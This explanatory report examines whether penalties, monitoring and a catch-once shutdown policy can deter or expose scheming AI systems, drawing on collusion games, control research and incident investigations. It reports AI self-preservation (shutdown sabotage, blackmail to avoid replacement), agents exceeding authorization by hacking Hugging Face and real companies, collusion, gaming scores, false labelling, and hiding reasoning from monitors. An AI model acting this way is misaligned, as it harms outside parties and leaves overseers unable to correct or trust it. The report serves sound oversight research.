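A more basic difficulty is that the AI might not gain anything from the company's wealth. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that a human owner may not want to spend money on an AI's private goals and could withdraw the assets as dividends. It suggests that owners of successful companies might let their AI managers use some of the assets for the AIs' own purposes, as a kind of salary. An audit firm that did this with a scheming model would be funding aims the firm does not understand.

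The same wealth could make AI systems more powerful. *How to Count AIs* responds that property held openly is easier to tax, monitor and confiscate than property an AI obtained in secret, and that people could still vote for limits on A-corps. Those safeguards work only if courts and governments keep control of the AI systems they regulate.

### A future worth protecting

Money and a permanent identity help deter an offender only if its later prospects affect its choices. DeBardeleben says that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves. A language model often begins each call with no memory of the last one, unless a developer has built software to supply that memory. An instance that will finish its job and stop in ten minutes has little obvious reason to protect its reputation for next year.

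A developer could try to make sanctions reach a model by training it to value its continued operation or good name. DeBardeleben warns that such a model might resist shutdown or hide its own defects to keep its authority. Human auditors already have this incentive to evade punishment. Andersen's staff shredded documents, and audit firms try to drag out investigations.

A larger penalty deters more offenders, but it also makes concealment more valuable to those who go ahead. For them, each percentage point off the chance of getting caught is worth 1% of G + S, the gain plus the sanction. If a fraud gains $200,000 and exposure costs only that gain, each point is worth $2,000. If exposure also costs $3 million, each point is worth $32,000, sixteen times as much. DeBardeleben concludes that penalties would help only if institutions could impose them reliably without giving the system new reasons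 to evade control, a condition he considers demanding.

*How to Count AIs* is more optimistic, and argues that a misaligned AI would have less to gain from going rogue if it could build up resources lawfully. This depends on how the AI's lawful prospects compare with what it could get by breaking the rules. An AI that expected to earn steadily for years might behave well to protect that income. But the income would not deter it from going rogue if it expected to succeed and end up beyond the reach of any court.

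Some models may already act as though they have a future to protect, which complicates DeBardeleben's claim that retraining is only feedback. A model that pursues a goal may resist changes to the goal, because its successor would no longer pursue it. Such a model could lose something by being retrained, so the prospect of retraining could affect what it does now. It might behave well to avoid retraining, or hide the conduct that would prompt it.

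It is also unclear what such a model would count as its own survival. *How to Count AIs* cites tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. *How to Count AIs* takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the models may have been responding to a more dramatic prompt.

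### Expecting the loss in time

An auditor hears about sanctions during training, from colleagues and in the news, and a model can learn about them from its training data or instructions. Telling a model about a penalty is therefore the easiest fix, but telling it in detail how it might get caught could help a scheming model avoid detection.

Penalties during training work differently because they can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never expects them. Idowu and colleagues describe systems that lower an agent's score when it colludes, sometimes also penalising several earlier steps that led to the collusion. In one simulation they cite, heavy enough penalties almost eliminated collusion among pricing programs that were still learning. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, a lower score no longer changes behaviour in this way. The operator can still restrict the agent's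 tools or exclude it from a market, but these measures deter the agent only if it foresees them and would lose something it pursues.

The penalty also has to follow from the offence. Idowu and colleagues note that it is extremely hard to work out which weights or training episodes produced collusion, or whether the agents coordinated deliberately. Suppose an innocent agent faces a chance q of receiving the same penalty by mistake. An agent now has a reason to hold back only when

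(p − q) × S > (1 − p) × G

Mistaken penalties weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for behaving well. In the original example, the partner faced a 10% chance of losing $3 million and refused the $200,000 bribe. If honest partners had a 5% chance of the same loss, the left side would fall from $300,000 to $150,000 while the right side stayed at $180,000, so the partner would accept the bribe.

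### Convicting an AI

Criminal law might seem a more direct way to punish AI, especially when it does serious harm and no person behind it has committed a crime. The usual objection is that a crime requires a guilty mind. But courts already convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' acts and intentions to them, and some offences require no proof of intent. By analogy, a legal system could convict an autonomous AI without first deciding whether it is conscious.

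Convicting an AI could publicly condemn the harm and might deter others, probably the developers and users who stood to lose a valuable system. But the law can already threaten those people directly. Punishing the AI would also require radical changes to criminal law, and blaming it might let the people responsible off too lightly. Smaller changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps along with broader civil liability, could deal with many of the same harms with fewer drawbacks.

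The public is more inclined to punish machines than this reasoning would suggest. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and another 244 people in a demographically representative replication. Each participant in the main study read about a harmful act by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war, and was told whether a human was supervising.

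Participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for AI programs and robots and 2.41 for humans, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. They considered the machines only slightly aware of what they were doing, with an average rating of 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

The researchers also asked what punishing a machine would achieve, using a five-point scale on which negative numbers meant disagreement. Participants doubted that punishment would deter the machine from future offences (−0.75) or give it the retribution it deserved (−0.89). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as preconditions for civil and criminal liability. Participants thought machines could learn from wrongdoing (0.55), but those who believed this more strongly did not favour punishment more.

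Many participants gave the machines no punishment. They also judged brief stories, before today's AI agents existed, and their doubts about deterrence are not evidence of how a model would respond. The survey is more useful as a guide to the politics of such sanctions. A proposal to let AI systems own property so that courts can take it away would face the strongest objection in the survey. Participants also assigned responsibility to manufacturers, supervisors and others connected with the machines, who already have something to lose.

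### What design can change and copying cannot

Several of these gaps result from current laws and engineering choices. A legislature could let AI systems hold property, and developers could give an agent a lasting memory and tell it about the penalties it faces. Developers might also be able to train it to care about its future, although DeBardeleben's warning is a good reason to hesitate.

Identity is harder to fix because anyone with a model's weights can run them again under another name. *How to Count AIs* responds that copied weights, like DNA in a test tube, can do nothing without computing power. If sellers of computing power dealt only with registered companies, a runaway copy would struggle to operate. But a registry works only where sellers check it, and it cannot stop someone from running a copy on their own machines.

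Even with a perfect registry, the size of the penalty would be uncertain. Shutting down one instance may barely set back a model whose goals extend to all its copies, but it may end everything the instance was working towards if that instance pursues only its current task. Nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of model they have by examining its weights.

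## Whether models behave better when penalties are threatened

Researchers can test which losses matter to a model by threatening it with one and watching what it does. Most experiments so far have used simple games in which language models play for tokens or profit. Telling a model that someone is watching has usually changed its behavior little. Fines sharply reduced collusion in one simulated market but made hardly any difference in another.

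### Punishment in a public-goods game

In a public-goods game, players decide how many of their tokens to put into a shared pot, which grows and is split equally among them. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a version with four players and ten rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token therefore creates 1.6 tokens for the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

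A second version adds punishment: after seeing what the others gave, a player can pay one token to take three from someone else. Keeping all 20 tokens leaves a player 12 better off than contributing them, so four such punishments cancel the gain. In the earlier human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, the average contribution in the last round was 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

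Teo ran the game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. With punishment, final contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

One possible reason is that the agents punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who gave more to the pot received more punishment. The largest model did punish low contributors more, but its contributions still fell from 8.01 tokens to 7.50.

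The agents may also not have known about the threat. Teo says the appendix reproduces every prompt they received, and none of the prompts for the contribution decision mentions punishment. The result is therefore weak evidence that models ignore threats. These models also adapted little to events of any kind. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose.

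### Agents that could choose sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) told seven copies of the same model about sanctions and had them play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. In the human experiment they adapted, 92.9% of participants had chosen the group with sanctions by the end.

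Some models did the same. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.71 of their 20 tokens, slightly more than the human average of 18.3. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, chose sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed 5.39 tokens on average.

The Llama agents cooperated but rarely punished anyone. They gave about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards, whereas people gave 166. Sanctions may still have made the agents cooperate, since a threat can deter without being used. However, the agents chose their own groups, and a model already inclined to cooperate may prefer the group with sanctions. GPT-4o-mini chose sanctions only 59% of the time, yet it contributed more than GPT-4o, which chose them 98% of the time.

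The explanations from o1-mini are more suggestive. One reason it gave for contributing nothing in the group without sanctions was that nothing there enforced cooperation. An agent would reason this way if penalties mattered to it, but a model's stated reasons don't always drive its choices.

### Warnings and fines in simulated markets

Price-fixing is a useful test because it is profitable and real regulators punish it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives its agents a two-sentence warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained high prices may lead to intervention or penalties. The warning omits the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty, so an agent has to guess both p and S in the deterrence inequality.

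*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports what happened when researchers gave similar notices to two agents selling rival products. Both ran on a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each unit cost $1 to make. Full competition would give a price of about $1.47, and two sellers acting as one monopoly would charge about $1.93. The researchers measured collusion by profit:

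collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (perfect monopoly), agents told only to maximise profit scored 0.44 over 300 rounds. They scored 0.28 when told that their behaviour would be monitored, and 0.44 when told that their thoughts would be monitored. The drop to 0.28 is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

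One notice had the opposite effect on agents whose prompt hinted at collusive practices without openly telling them to collude. These agents colluded significantly more when they were also told that their thoughts would be monitored, but the AI model that graded their written reasoning did not rate it as more collusive.

Telling this small model not to collude, with or without a reminder to avoid penalties, made it worse at the game. Average prices rose to $1.90 or more while profits fell, which hurt both customers and sellers. The researchers found that GPT-5.4, a more capable model, followed such instructions better.

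They also tried real fines, set by another copy of the model acting as a warden. The collusion score fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.39. But the fines came to only a few percent of profit, while collusion accounted for nearly a fifth of it, so an agent that weighed the penalty correctly would have paid the fines and kept colluding.

Stronger enforcement worked better in a different market game. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had pairs of agents decide how much of several goods to produce, a setting in which earlier agents had learned to divide the market between them. They ran the game 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion, the second gave the agents a written ban, and the third had a public list of offences, sanctions and ways to return to good standing. Under the third regime, software checked the market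 results for signs of collusion and applied the listed sanctions.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% with automatic enforcement. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The software never rewrote an agent's decisions, so the agents changed what they produced. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute this to the incentives and to the public information about the rules, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

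This is the best evidence here that a penalty can change a model's conduct while its weights stay the same. It also resembles the result in Gujarat, where the threat of being struck off did little until someone regularly checked the auditors' readings. But the experiment gave these agents the goal of making a profit, and the sanctions counted against that goal. A scheming model has a goal of its own, and a fine may not interfere with it.

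### Collusion that outlasts its reward

The agents in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) are closer to AI auditors. Two agents each check a piece of computer code and then decide whether to accept the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has seen its partner's complete record, but the record is far too long for the 200-character messages between them, so following the rule always means rejecting. The agents earn 10 points for correctly judging whether the partner did the task properly, so they usually score higher by breaking the rule and accepting.

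Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted each other's work in two rounds, then saved the history. He restarted play from each history several times, changing one thing each time, so that he could compare a pair with itself. He used 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
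|---|---|---|---|
| None: reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Neither removing the reward nor adding an unexplained penalty ended the collusion. An audit message naming the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two models. The penalty was modest. It only cancelled the 10 points for correctly accepting good work, so an agent sure of its partner's work would have earned zero either way.

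With one of the two agents replaced and the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. Even when the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

These results favour removal over incentives because the habit no longer depended on the reward that had started it. It persisted because the agents could read in their record of past rounds that they had accepted summaries before, and why. Deleting the whole record ended the habit at once, but deleting part of it usually did not. However, fresh agents could learn the habit again while the reward remained, as the last row of the table shows.

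Fixing the cause also worked. When Cahyono told the agents that complete records would now fit, the colluding agents accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Wiping the memory worked because the underlying models followed the rule when they started afresh. A scheming model whose aims are in its weights would not follow it even then, so the model itself would have to be removed. The agents in this game had also adapted to a rule that nobody could satisfy in the normal way, which is quite different from plotting against a developer. Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded within ten rounds, so the figures may overstate how persistent collusion is.

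### Reliability scores and escalating penalties

Any system of penalties gives a dishonest agent something new to exploit. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. Some had instructions to win at any cost, and others ran on a model given further training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and the penalty was removal from the game.

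When every report led to removal, bad agents filed false reports against their rivals. In the marketing and chatbot games, good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. The specially trained agents filed false reports even though their training had not involved reporting. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too.

The most robust alternative gave each agent a reliability score:

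reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that a checking model confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report cuts the score to 1/3 and a second cuts it to 1/6. Each further false report counts more heavily than the last, so an agent cannot keep its score up by mixing true reports with false ones.

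Ye and Steinhardt tested this system and four others in 12 combinations of game and bad agent. It ranked first or second in 11 of them at separating rule-breakers from other agents. This result is evidence against the view that AI agents will inevitably turn any sanction to their own advantage.

But a good result here means that the system removed the right agents, not that bad agents became honest to protect their scores. The scores only determined how much weight their reports carried. In the terms used for human auditors, the system incapacitates offenders and informs others about them, but may not deter anyone. It also depends on removed agents staying out, which Leibo and colleagues try to guarantee with their identity proposals.

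### Threatening to replace the model

Losing points in a game may mean little to a model, so a threat to replace it might seem a more serious test. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments with 16 models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company and could read the company's emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the scenario.

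This experiment did not really test deterrence, because the model would be replaced however well it behaved. It does show that a model may resist a loss by attacking the person who imposes it, much as DeBardeleben warned about systems that value their own continuation.

Newer models have done better. Anthropic found almost no blackmail when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated. A better score can therefore come from better conduct or from better recognition of tests.

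### How a training penalty differs

The penalties in these experiments left the models' weights alone. A model read about the loss, or saw it in its results, and either took it into account or did not. A penalty during training changes the model instead. In one common method, the software adjusts the weights after each scored attempt roughly as follows:

change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × direction that makes the attempt more likely

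If a fraudulent attempt scores below average, training adjusts the model to make fraud less likely. The model doesn't have to expect the penalty for this to work, so the effect can last after the developer stops applying it. A sanction, by contrast, gives an actor a reason to behave without changing the actor itself, so it works only while the actor expects it.

Training still depends on detection. If undetected fraud adds G to the score and detected fraud subtracts S, fraud changes the average score by

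(1 − p) × G − p × S

Under the deterrence inequality, training discourages fraud overall when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain, but it can also teach a model to distinguish fraud that is likely to be caught from fraud that isn't. If the scoring software catches false entries in sales records but misses them in payroll, the model may learn to falsify only payroll. Similarly, penalising a model for what appears in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions rather than abandon them.

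Training can also change behavior it was not meant to change. Agents trained on bad medical advice, for example, began to file false reports. But training does not need the model's cooperation. The researchers in the DeepSeek pricing game found a way to avoid relying on cooperation without retraining the model. They added a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations while it was writing. This lowered the average price to $1.49, which was closer to the competitive price than under any warning or fine.

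### What small games can show

In these games, the researchers chose both what the agents could gain and how they were penalized. They told the agents to pursue profit, or gave them points to earn, and then took some away. A scheming model would be after something its developer did not choose and may not know about. A model that ignores a fine in a pricing game might still be deterred by the threat of retraining, and one that obeys the fine might still cheat when something it values more is at stake.

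A capable scheming model would also have reason to behave well in any experiment it recognised. It could gain little by colluding in a toy market, and misconduct there might expose it. Good behaviour under threat is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do when it believed nobody was checking.

Failures are more informative, particularly when a developer plans to rely on the measure that failed. A written ban that doesn't restrain an agent with no hidden aims is a poor safeguard against one that has them. The same goes for replacing one colluding agent while leaving the other's memory and the reward in place. These failures could disappear in later models, since the weakest responses came mostly from small or older ones. More capable models would understand penalties better, but they would also be better at judging when they could escape them.

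A better experiment would start with models trained to pursue a hidden goal. Researchers could give them a chance to advance that goal by cheating, and randomly vary the probability of detection and the consequences of being caught. The penalty would have to set back the hidden goal, for example by retraining the model or, if staying in operation would help the model achieve that goal, shutting it down. Models that behaved honestly would have to avoid the penalty. None of the experiments described here varied all of these things together, so they cannot show how large or how likely a penalty would have to be to keep a scheming model honest.

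## What counts as catching a model red-handed

The catch-once strategy requires a developer to recognise deliberate wrongdoing and be sure enough of it to withdraw a model, although it does not rely on threats. Deliberate wrongdoing is easier to establish when a model does something forbidden than when an AI auditor fails to report something. Developers often cannot tell why a model acted, even when they know which model it was.

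### A definition based on rates

In 2024 Redwood Research defined a catch as a developer finding inputs, such as a task and its accompanying files, on which a model takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for opportunities to take them. A typical catastrophic action would be the model copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

The definition applies to the model the developer has deployed or is about to deploy. Catching a different model trained in a similar way might justify a shutdown, but would be less useful for learning how to stop the deployed model's next attempt.

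Some evidence raises suspicion without amounting to a catch. A string of random-looking text may make a model misbehave, but researchers cannot easily tell whether it exposed a hidden aim or tricked the model into acting as if it had one. A model might also admit to scheming when asked, or write about faking good behaviour without ever acting on it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* explains that actions matter more because a scheming model must at some point act differently from an honest one to pursue its own aims, but it may never confess. Actions are also likely to persuade outsiders more than most other evidence.

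### One incident among a million tasks

Suppose an honest model makes a serious error, such as deleting the wrong files, once in 100,000 tasks on average. Over a million tasks, it will make that error about ten times, and there is only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it never makes it. If a developer finds one such deletion in a million tasks, or even ten, that is no more than we would expect from an honest model.

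Repeating the situation helps show whether the original deletion was a random slip. The developer runs the task another 100 times with the same instructions, files and tools. If the deletion was a slip, each repeat has a 1-in-100,000 chance of another, and two or more deletions would occur in only about one in two million such experiments. Thirty deletions would mean that something about the situation regularly leads this model to delete files.

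The deletions may still have an innocent cause. The developer chose this situation because something went wrong in it, and an honest model might delete the files 30% of the time if its instructions wrongly described them as temporary. The developer can check by correcting the instructions and running the task again. If the deletions stop, the model had probably misunderstood. If they continue, and happen mainly when losing the files would help the model escape, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

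*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran repeats of this kind after Claude models reached real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of the repeats, so its conduct was not a fluke. Newer models did so in about 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but took its access to the company's systems as permission to attack them. It attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that it had partly misjudged what it was allowed to do.

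Calculating a rate also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which most incident reports omit. Of the reports Lemieux and Abouzeid examined, only the one from the UK government's AI Security Institute includes it. Ten of the institute's 122 test runs, or about 8%, contained actions that nobody had authorized. The rate in ordinary use could be very different, because the institute had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

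Tests for scheming have a similar weakness, because models may behave differently in the real world. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) therefore proposes searching public sources for real incidents. But outside a test, it is harder to repeat the situation or even establish who acted. Only one of Lemieux and Abouzeid's cases involves a deployed system, an agent that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. An anonymous person was operating the agent, and Lemieux and Abouzeid have little confidence that it acted on its own.

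### Who acted and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the evidence about who acted separately from the evidence about why. They coded 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026 and grouped them into 16 entries. They have high confidence that an AI agent performed the actions in 13 entries, but high confidence in the explanation for only one, collusion between pricing agents, which researchers had studied in economic experiments. Their confidence in the explanation is medium for seven entries and low for eight. The sample cannot show how common such incidents are, because it includes only those that someone noticed and disclosed.

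Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents changed, but the facts about who acted did not. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. In follow-up experiments, Claude Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

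Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore treat a model's written reasoning as its account of what it did, not as proof of its motive. Actions can be better evidence of intent. At BF Borgers, for example, staff had changed the dates on old working papers, which is hard to do by accident. Redwood Research thinks developers can probably set things up so that a model cannot escape without doing something equally deliberate. Even then, the model might have a reason other than scheming, although Redwood considers the plausible alternatives worrying too.

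### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This is one of the best-documented cases, but the motive is still in dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote.

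Each agent had to obtain a secret code by exploiting one particular software flaw, which was often impossible. The agents had found another way to work out the code, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their method. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, based on their reasoning. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The scoring program appeared to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

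According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Hugging Face's own investigators thought instead that the agents were trying to cheat, having inferred that the company held the answers. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct code but believed the method mattered too, which is closer to METR's view. None of them disputes that the agents carried out the attack.

Some agents clearly knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems. This is strong evidence of deliberate wrongdoing but weaker evidence of scheming. The agents were apparently trying to get a good score, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

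A developer does not have to establish a model's motive before withdrawing it. Redwood's case for catching models also covers those that cause disasters in pursuit of a reward. Motive matters more when the developer decides what to fix. An agent that cheats because its task is impossible might behave well on a task it can do, but an agent with a hidden aim could pursue it in any task.

Repeating the situation might have helped establish the motive, but METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. Shutting a model down can therefore make its behaviour harder to explain, unless investigators can still run it safely. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

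### Convicting an auditor of silence

An honest agent has no reason to break into a company, but even honest auditors sometimes overlook faults. A dishonest auditor can contribute to a fraud by saying nothing.

The agents at Hugging Face could have reported one another. METR found that between three and six considered alerting people, but none did. Their reasons included that reporting was not their task and that they saw no way to do it. Someone who saw only their silence could not have told whether they had these reasons or wanted to protect the other agents.

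In Redwood Research's scenario of the planted security hole, the evidence against the reviewing instance is the difference between the tests it wrote and those an honest reviewer would probably have written. To judge how much that difference proves, investigators need to estimate how often honest reviewers omit the same tests.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI auditor is colluding with the model it audits. Investigators give the auditor work with a planted fault. An honest auditor misses such a fault 10% of the time, and a colluding one misses it 90% of the time. Among 1,000 such auditors, 45 of the 50 colluding ones and 95 of the 950 honest ones would miss the fault. One miss therefore raises the chance of collusion to 45 / (45 + 95), or about 32%, so the auditor is still probably honest.

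If the auditor misses several faults, and each miss is independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

odds of collusion after n misses = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.90 / 0.10)ⁿ

Each miss multiplies the odds of collusion by nine. Two misses raise the probability to 81%, and three raise it to about 97%. Each fault the auditor reports divides the odds by nine, as long as a colluding auditor would have had the same reason to hide it.

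These results depend heavily on how often honest auditors miss the faults and on how likely collusion seemed at the start. If the faults are so subtle that honest auditors miss half of them, three misses raise the chance of collusion from 5% to only about 23%. Redwood mentions an estimate of 25% for the chance that a model turns out to be scheming. Someone who started at 25% for collusion would be 75% sure of it after one miss in the original example, while someone who started at 1% would be only about 8% sure. These two people could agree on every fact about the audit and still disagree about whether to withdraw the auditor.

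Redwood Research distinguishes a single action that is clearly an attack from a pattern of actions that each prove little but together prove a lot. It considers patterns much more confusing to reason about, and an auditor's misses usually form a pattern.

Investigators will find their work easier if they catch the auditor's partner first. Redwood expects that a developer who caught one instance in its scenario could probably catch the others easily. A false statement is also better evidence than silence. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe simulations in which Claude models acting as judges knowingly gave false labels to protect behaviour they treated as morally important.

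An auditor may also stay silent without helping the model it audits. Redwood notes that an instance might see another's escape attempt, decide the moment is wrong, and neither join in nor report it. The attempt then fails without anyone catching it, and the silent instance looks just like one that noticed nothing.

### Copies that share a blind spot

The 97% figure assumes that if an honest auditor misses one fault, it is no more likely to miss the next. Three copies of one model checking the same fault do not meet this condition. They have the same weights, so whatever makes one copy overlook the fault will probably make the others overlook it too.

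If honest copies always find or miss a fault together, the second and third misses add no evidence, and the chance of collusion stays at 32%. In a milder case, each further honest copy might have an 80% chance of missing a fault that the first one missed. If colluding copies still miss it 90% of the time, each extra miss multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, instead of by nine. After three misses, the chance of collusion is then only about 37%.

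Testing the auditor on different faults gives better evidence than adding copies, but its misses may still be correlated if it is bad at spotting that kind of fault. Reviews by people, or by a model with different training, can help show whether the faults were hard to find.

METR's investigation had a related problem. There were so many long transcripts that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running on that same model. In its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

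In one case, an agent submitted malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysing agent to review the case, and that agent replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacking agent had approval from its fellow agents.

METR did not see either analysing agent clearly lie, but it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it. The model also made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, though people could not have read so much material in the time available.

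Shared weights can also make catching one copy of a model more informative. If the collusion comes from the weights, proof against one copy is evidence against all of them, but if it comes from that copy's instructions or memory, the others may be innocent.

### False accusations and missed ones

Requiring more misses before accusing an auditor protects honest auditors but lets more colluding ones escape. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 1,000 auditors, 50 of them colluding, and each auditor is tested on three independent faults.

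| Misses needed for an accusation | Honest auditors accused | Colluding auditors not accused |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 257 of 950 | 0 of 50 |
| At least two | 27 of 950 | 1 of 50 |
| All three | 1 of 950 | 14 of 50 |

Even if an accusation requires two misses, more than a third of the accused auditors are honest, because honest auditors far outnumber dishonest ones.

The best rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the chance that an auditor is colluding, H the harm from leaving a colluding auditor in place and C the cost of withdrawing an honest one. On average, withdrawing the auditor is better when

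q > C / (C + H)

If the harm is ten times the cost, the threshold is about 9%, so a single miss is enough.

Redwood Research nevertheless wants developers to be extremely confident before they count something as a catch. Otherwise, a promise to shut down after a catch would be too burdensome to make, since developers would expect to withdraw many innocent models. Weak evidence would also be less likely to persuade governments, and researchers who studied an innocent model as an example of scheming would draw the wrong lessons.

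A developer can still act on weaker evidence if it responds in stages. It loses much less by pausing a model than by withdrawing it permanently, so a pause requires less proof. If the loss from a pause is a hundredth of the harm it could prevent, about a 1% chance that the suspicion is correct is enough to justify it. Redwood expects small investigations to lead to larger ones, with the most thorough perhaps taking place while the company is temporarily shut down.

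A false accusation mostly harms the developer and its customers, while failing to catch real misconduct may harm an outsider, as it did at Hugging Face. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore demand too much proof. It would also have a reason to prefer innocent explanations, so outsiders should check them.

Legal definitions can be narrower still. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but its provision on deception excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside the law's definition, although they leave the final answer to a separate legal analysis. A developer might therefore have enough evidence to withdraw a model but no duty under that law to report the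 model's behaviour.

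## What shutting a model down after one catch achieves

The catch-once strategy ends a model's use after the first confirmed catch, which sharply limits how many attempts a scheming model gets, whatever its goals are. The prospect of shutdown may also discourage a first attempt, but only if the model expects to gain enough from staying in use, and a model about to be replaced has almost nothing to gain.

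### Why run a model you may have to stop

Redwood Research proposed the strategy in 2024, in *Catching AIs red-handed*. A common worry about dangerous AI is that a single safety failure at a bad moment could allow an irreversible escape. Redwood pointed out that a scheming model has a similar problem, because its later chances are much worse if someone notices its first serious attempt. So researchers should concentrate on the period before the first catch, and count a safety plan as a success if a scheming model either never causes a catastrophe or gets caught before it can.

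Redwood wants companies to commit in advance to stop deploying any model that has demonstrably tried to escape, because they may have to act fast and many people will oppose a shutdown at the time. It acknowledges that this might seem an absurdly weak demand. Another objection is that a company that suspects a model might try to escape should not deploy it at all. Redwood answers "maybe", but describes several situations in which deploying it could be reasonable.

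One reason a developer might plan to shut a model down after one catch is that it thinks scheming is unlikely. Suppose it first estimates a 25% chance that the model is scheming, and later evidence lowers this to 10%. It might then be willing to set up monitoring that would catch an escape attempt, but not to make the much larger effort of using a known schemer safely. If a scheming model had a 5% chance of escaping before anyone caught it, the overall risk of escape would be 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. That is high for a catastrophe, though it would be low for most business risks.

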